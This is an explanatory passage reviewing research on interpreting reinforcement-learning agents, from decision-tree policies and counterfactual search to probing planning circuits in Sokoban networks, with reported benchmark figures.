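Measuring the error is the most direct answer to Rudin's worry that readers can't tell when an explanation is wrong. If a tree matches the network on all of 1,000 states drawn independently from the network's episodes, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree on fewer than 0.3% of such states. People rely on medical tests with much higher error rates. A single decision is even easier to check, because anyone with access to both models can run them on that state and discard the explanation if their actions differ.

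Measuring how closely an explanation matches the agent in familiar states doesn't establish how closely it will match in new ones, however many familiar states are tested. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that this is a limit in principle. It holds even if the agent picks the best action according to an internal model that correctly predicts the effects of every action in training, and the observer has complete data on those effects.

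In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. In the training population, the average outcome is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so the system prefers A. It then has to treat patients whose blood pressure a second drug holds at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit the training data exactly. For the new patients, one predicts 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the other predicts 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. The system would choose A with the first model and B with the second, and we can't tell from its past behaviour which model it has.

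The data still narrow the possibilities. In this example, they show that A's advantage over B is between −0.4 and 0.8. If the whole range were above zero, an observer could be sure that the system wouldn't choose B. The range is 1.2 wide, which is twice the 60% share of training patients whose blood pressure differed from the new fixed level. If only 10% had differed, the width would be 0.2, and the data might well settle the choice. Predictions about new situations are therefore safer the more often similar conditions occurred in training.

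Counting how often the tree and the network choose the same action can't show whether they compute it the same way. In the grid world with 342 combinations, the tree matches the network on every one, but the network could be either comparing positions or looking up stored answers.

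## Can the gap be closed?

Researchers have tried four ways to address the gap between the explanation and the model that acts. One is to put a readable model in control of the agent, so that people can read the model that acts instead of a separate one. The other three keep the network and either query it directly, train it to act on its own explanation, or study the computation inside it.

### Putting a readable model in control

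When a decision tree controls the agent, anyone who reads the tree is reading the policy the agent follows. The tree also sets the agent's actions in states that never came up in training, so a reader can work out those actions in advance. But such a tree is hard to train. Gradient descent improves a network through many tiny adjustments, each of which slightly changes the output. In a tree with yes-or-no questions, a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves the output unchanged but occasionally sends a state to a completely different action.

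Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, got around this with soft decision trees. They trained the trees on reward instead of copying a network, then hardened them so that each branching point asks about a single input. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary tree to the choices of the best agent in each task. The average returns were:

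| Task | Network | Soft tree | Hardened tree | Copied tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| LunarLander | 87.7 | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
| Wildfire tracking | −86.7 | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

The soft trees matched or beat the networks, but they are hard to read. Hardening a tree makes it readable but changes its policy, and in LunarLander this lowered the return by 186 points. Someone who runs the soft tree but reads the hardened one is reading a different policy from the one running, as is someone who reads a copy of a network. Running the hardened tree avoids this problem but gives a lower return.

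In wildfire tracking, the hardened tree still did far better than the network. Two drones have to stay above two fires that spread from the south-east of the map to the north-west. The tree doesn't use the commands for south and east, so a reader can see at once that a drone couldn't follow a fire spreading the other way.

In *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021), Topin, Milani and colleagues made building the tree part of the agent's task. Suppose the cart-pole's inputs all run from 0 to 1, with an angle of 0.5 for an upright pole. At the start of each time step, the agent has only the bounds 0 and 1 for each input. It can push the cart or test an input, for example by checking whether the angle is at most 0.5. If it is not, the bounds on the angle become 0.5 and 1, and the agent can then push or run another test. Each test carries a small penalty, and every push resets the bounds.

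A neural network makes these choices, but it receives only the bounds, never the inputs themselves. The same bounds always lead to the same question or the same push, so one can follow both answers to every question and write down the whole policy as a tree. The tree then replaces the network without changing a single action. (To speed up learning, a second network that estimates Q-values does receive the full state, but only during training.)

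The advantage over copying is clearest when the tree has to be small. In one test, a car can use a slow, safe lane or two faster lanes with occasional potholes. A shallow tree can't represent all the potholes. VIPER's trees imitated an expert that changes lanes to avoid them, and received little reward, while the trees that Topin and colleagues trained used the safe lane. Without a depth limit, their best version averaged 49.18 out of a possible 50, compared with 46.31 for VIPER. This method makes learning harder, since the agent has to learn which questions to ask as well as which actions to take. The test problems were also very simple, and the pothole task has only one input.

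### The best possible small tree

For small problems, an algorithm can find the best tree of a given size and prove that no better one exists. Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, did this by writing the whole task as linear equations and inequalities. Let x(s, a) be the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, with later times counting for less. The expected return is then

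Σ x(s, a) R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for that action. The numbers have to balance, because an agent leaves a state as often as it enters it:

Σ x(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

The sum on the left covers all actions in s, and p₀(s) is the probability of starting there. P is the probability of moving from s′ to s after action a′. Further constraints force x(s, a) to zero unless a tree with at most seven questions chooses a in s. A standard solver then looks for the tree with the highest return.

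Vos and Verwer compared these trees with VIPER's on 13 problems, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best policy of any size scores 1. VIPER copied a perfect policy in this test, so its low scores weren't caused by a poor teacher. Given two hours, the direct search matched or beat VIPER on 11 problems and scored close to 1 on eight. On seven, it proved that its tree was the best of that size.

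On a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent slips and has to avoid holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68. The perfect policy often crosses the right side of the lake, so VIPER used some of its tree's few leaves to copy the policy's actions there. But the agent following that small tree never reached the right side, and it fell into holes on the left that those leaves could have helped it avoid.

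The method requires the probability of every transition, which is rarely available outside small, artificial problems. Solving time also grows steeply with the size of the problem. The solver took two seconds on a 4-by-4 lake but couldn't finish the 12-by-12 lake within two hours. In tic-tac-toe, with 2,424 states, the search reached 0.43 in that time, while VIPER scored 0.80.

### Training an ordinary tree with gradients

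Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, needed neither a full model of the task nor a hardening step. Their method, SYMPOL, keeps an ordinary tree in control throughout training. When the tree acts, it rounds the answer to each question to yes or no. When the algorithm calculates how to improve the tree, it proceeds as if there had been no rounding, which gives an inexact but usable direction. A neural network estimates values during training and plays no part in the finished policy. The table compares SYMPOL with a network, a tree copied from that network, and a hardened soft tree:

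| Task | Network | SYMPOL | Copied tree, depth 8 | Hardened soft tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | 128 |
| Acrobot (a two-part pendulum) | −72 | −80 | −75 | −205 |
| LunarLander | 241 | −57 | −150 | −221 |
| Mountain Car, continuous | 95 | 94 | 96 | −10 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −854 | −1,343 |

SYMPOL's trees had about 50 nodes on average, counting questions and leaves. They came close to the network in three of these tasks and beat it in a grid world with lava, by 0.953 to 0.760. In LunarLander they scored far lower than the network. Marton and colleagues say trees suit categories better than physical quantities, because each question tests only one input. Their LunarLander network also scored nearly three times as much as the one in Silva and colleagues' comparison, so the soft tree that matched a network in that comparison had a much lower score to reach.

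One of their grid worlds shows the benefit of using the tree itself as the agent. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but reading it showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree solved the changed levels.

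This is the same kind of fault as running past the coin in CoinRun. A tree copied from a network, with the rule "go right", would fit both a network that seeks the coin and one that ignores it, so a reader can't tell from the rule which network the tree came from. If the tree itself controls the agent, the rule determines how the agent will behave when the coin moves. The neural policies in Marton and colleagues' experiment had the same fault, but finding it there would have required suitable test levels.

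### Replacing the network with a program

A copied tree can also replace the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a method that copies a network into a tree, converts the tree into a short Python program and runs the program in place of the network. The program's tests can compare two inputs, such as the heights of the ball and the paddle. On the Atari games, trees that could test only one input at a time never came close to the networks' performance, however large the trees were.

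With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their networks in six of eight Atari games. They also matched the networks on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and a swimmer, but failed on a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. Success on the half-cheetah may depend on which network the tree copies, because Ringer and Tokic's much larger tree, made with the same procedure, earned only 56% of its network's return.

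A person can correct such an agent by editing its program. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent earned its reward by shooting enemies and rarely brought the divers it had collected to the surface. With one added line that made it go up whenever it had a diver on board, it saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

In Pong, one of the program's six questions used the opponent's height, which is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. The program therefore did badly in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Using the ball's height instead fixed this without hurting performance in the normal game. The original question isn't evidence that the network relied on the opponent, because either height would fit the network's choices almost equally well. Once the program is in control, that uncertainty about the network no longer affects what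 the agent will do.

These programs depend on meaningful inputs. In the Atari tests, the program received object coordinates from the console's memory instead of the screen image. If those inputs leave out the oxygen level in Seaquest or the walls in Ms. Pac-Man, no program can take them into account. An agent that works from a camera would need another model, probably a neural network, to find the objects, and reading the program wouldn't reveal that network's mistakes.

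### Questioning the network directly

If the network has to stay in control, researchers can skip the copy and run the network itself on similar states to see which actions it chooses. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) uses an exact search to find the region around the current state in which the action stays the same, and the smallest change to the state that alters the action.

The search needs a definition of distance. Numerical inputs count by how far they move, and categories count as 1 if they differ at all:

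d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + number of categories that differ

Two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with the current state and record the network's action.
2. Run the network on every neighbour.
3. If a neighbour leads to the same action, add it to the region and examine its neighbours in turn.
4. If it leads to a different action, record it as a counterfactual and go no further in that direction.
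5. Stop when there is nothing left to examine, and report the counterfactuals closest to the start.

The search can't miss a closest counterfactual. The agent takes the original action in every state nearer to the start, so none of them blocks the search from reaching it.

Elashkin and Grumberg tested this on Taxi, in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drives to another. In one state, the taxi is on the passenger's square and the trained network chooses to pick the passenger up. The region contains only three states, which differ only in the destination. Moving the taxi one square or putting the passenger at another landmark changes the action. The network's choice therefore depends on the taxi and the passenger being in the same place, but not on the destination.

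In another state, the trained network drives south towards the passenger, and the region contains 125 states. Halfway through training, the network drove north, away from the passenger, and the region contained only that state.

The same search could also tell the two networks apart in the two-row grid world by moving the coin one square at a time, since only the network that seeks the coin would change direction.

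An exact search requires discrete states because a continuous input has no next value. If a cart-pole network pushes right at angles of 0.10 and 0.11 radians, it might still push left at 0.105, and no finite number of tests can rule this out. The state must also consist of separate, meaningful variables. An 80-by-80 grey image is discrete, but it has up to 12,800 neighbours that differ by one shade in one pixel, and about 82 million states are two such changes away. Even if the search found the smallest change, a few slightly darker pixels would explain little.

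The answers are exact for the distance the researcher has chosen. In Taxi, moving the passenger to the other side of town counts as a distance of 1, the same as moving the taxi by one square, and a different rule could change which counterfactual is closest. Also, only 404 of the game's 500 states can ever occur.

Interpreting the size of a region also requires a person who knows what the agent should do. Elashkin and Grumberg reasonably interpret the three-state region for picking up the passenger as a sign of precision and, in a different grid world, a two-state region for moving forward as a sign of brittleness. The search treats the network as a black box, so it also can't show how the network computes its action.

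### Training an agent to use its own explanation

Many agents have a memory, which is a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Researchers can train a decoder, a small extra network that translates this memory into something readable. A decoder can show that the memory contains a piece of information, but the agent may not use that information to choose its actions.

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, tried to make the decoded message part of the agent's decisions. Their agent moves around a five-room building. The four outer rooms contain identical ducks, each with a different made-up name. The agent is told one name and gets a reward for reaching that duck. The names occasionally change rooms, so the agent has to remember which duck is where. The decoder turns the agent's memory into a message that gives the room for each name.

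Feeding the message back into the agent isn't enough. The memory already contains the same information, so training gives the agent no reason to use the message. Roy and colleagues therefore sometimes replace the current memory with an earlier one:

new memory = f(current observation, latest message, earlier memory)

After this replacement, the message is the agent's only record of what it has learned since the earlier memory. In the experiments, the earlier memory always came from the start of the episode, so the agent effectively forgot everything except the message.

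They tried three training goals for the moment after the replacement: collecting as much reward as possible, reconstructing the lost memory, and acting as the agent would have acted with its memory intact.

Roy and colleagues then tested the messages by inserting a false one at the start of a trial. It placed the named duck in a randomly chosen room, and they recorded whether the agent went there next. An ordinary decoder must fail this test because its output doesn't affect the agent's actions. With the message fed back, the agent went to the chosen room only slightly more often than chance. All three versions of the new method raised this rate substantially when the message was a simple table of rooms. When the message was a sentence, such as one saying that the dax is in the blue room, training for reward worked best and training to reconstruct the memory had little success. All the agents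 earned similarly high returns.

This is stronger evidence than a decoder's accuracy, because changing the explanation changes what the agent does. But the researchers had to reset the agent's memory whenever they inserted a false message, so the test shows that the agent follows the message when it has no other information. With its memory intact, the agent might still rely mainly on that memory. A true message would then describe the information the agent has, but the agent wouldn't be using the message to act.

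The method has other limitations. The decoder learns from the correct location of every duck, and such labels may not exist for a more complicated task. The message also has to include everything that matters for the agent's behaviour, because of the memory reset. Four names and four rooms fit easily into a message, but a full account of a game of StarCraft might not. The messages describe where things are, and Roy and colleagues leave goals and plans to future work. They also warn that training for reward worked well partly because an accurate message was the most useful one in this task, which may not be true of other tasks.

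### Looking inside a Sokoban agent

Two studies looked for a plan inside acting networks that play the puzzle game Sokoban. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In both studies, the agent's network passes each position through its three layers three times before every move. The network has no built-in model of the game, yet it solves more puzzles if it gets extra time before its first move. This suggests that it plans ahead, but the behaviour could have another cause.

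Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that predict a feature from the numbers inside a network. As *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* explains, such a simple classifier could hardly work out the feature by itself, so if it succeeds, the network's numbers must already represent it.

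Each layer of the network has 32 numbers for each square of the board. One probe used these numbers to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it wouldn't. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes did much better than similar classifiers that were given the board itself. Their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows. The predictions also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, as one would expect if the network was still improving its plan.

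To check whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then altered the network's numbers so that they represented "never" along the short route and a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. The change counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they made changes of similar size using random probes:

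| Layer altered | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control matters because random changes also sent the agent the long way round in about 30% of cases, though the rate varied widely between random probes. The trained probes did much better, especially for the agent's own route.

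Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with another network of the same design. They inspected all 96 of its channels, the grids of numbers in its memory, and found that many could be read without a probe. In one channel, for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will later move right. They counted 59 "path channels", which hold parts of future paths. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

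They also worked out how the network builds a path. Some of its weights mark the first squares next to boxes and targets. Others extend the path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few squares, so that another route can replace it.

### Is this another simplified model?

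The gap can be closed in one sense, though a probe is itself a second trained model, and it reduces 32 numbers to one of five labels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe their own account as partial. They couldn't find a meaning for 21 of the 96 channels, and their clearest diagrams of the weights show averages or idealised patterns that individual weights don't match exactly. Someone who predicts the agent's moves from the arrows alone will sometimes be wrong, as they would be if they used a copied tree.

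Researchers can test the description by changing the acting network, whereas altering a copied tree changes only the tree. When Bush and colleagues altered the plan, the acting network produced the new moves, so the plan is one of the causes of its behaviour. An accurate probe alone can't show this, for the same reason an ordinary decoder can't.

A successful intervention doesn't show that the description is complete, because the network may have other mechanisms that lead to the same moves, as the cheese-seeking maze network probably did. Adding numbers to a network's memory can also put it in a condition that never arises in play, as blurring the screen can. Failed interventions are informative too. In Taufeeque and colleagues' tests, changing the channels for box movements produced the intended move 86.3% of the time, but changing those for the agent's own movements did so only 53.2%.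 They explain that the channels for the agent's movements matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

This kind of analysis takes a lot of work. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected every channel by hand, and Bush and colleagues had to guess in advance which features might make up a plan. Sokoban also makes the search easier, because each square of the board has its own place in the network. A robot's or language model's network may not have such a layout. Bush and colleagues did find signs of planning in a different type of Sokoban network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

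The best evidence that the Sokoban description captures something real is that Taufeeque and colleagues used it to help the agent solve a larger level than any it had trained on. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. They reasoned that longer paths fade before they are complete, so they multiplied the weights that extend paths by a factor of 1.4. The agent then solved a 40-by-40 level, which a network that had only stored answers for small boards could not have done.
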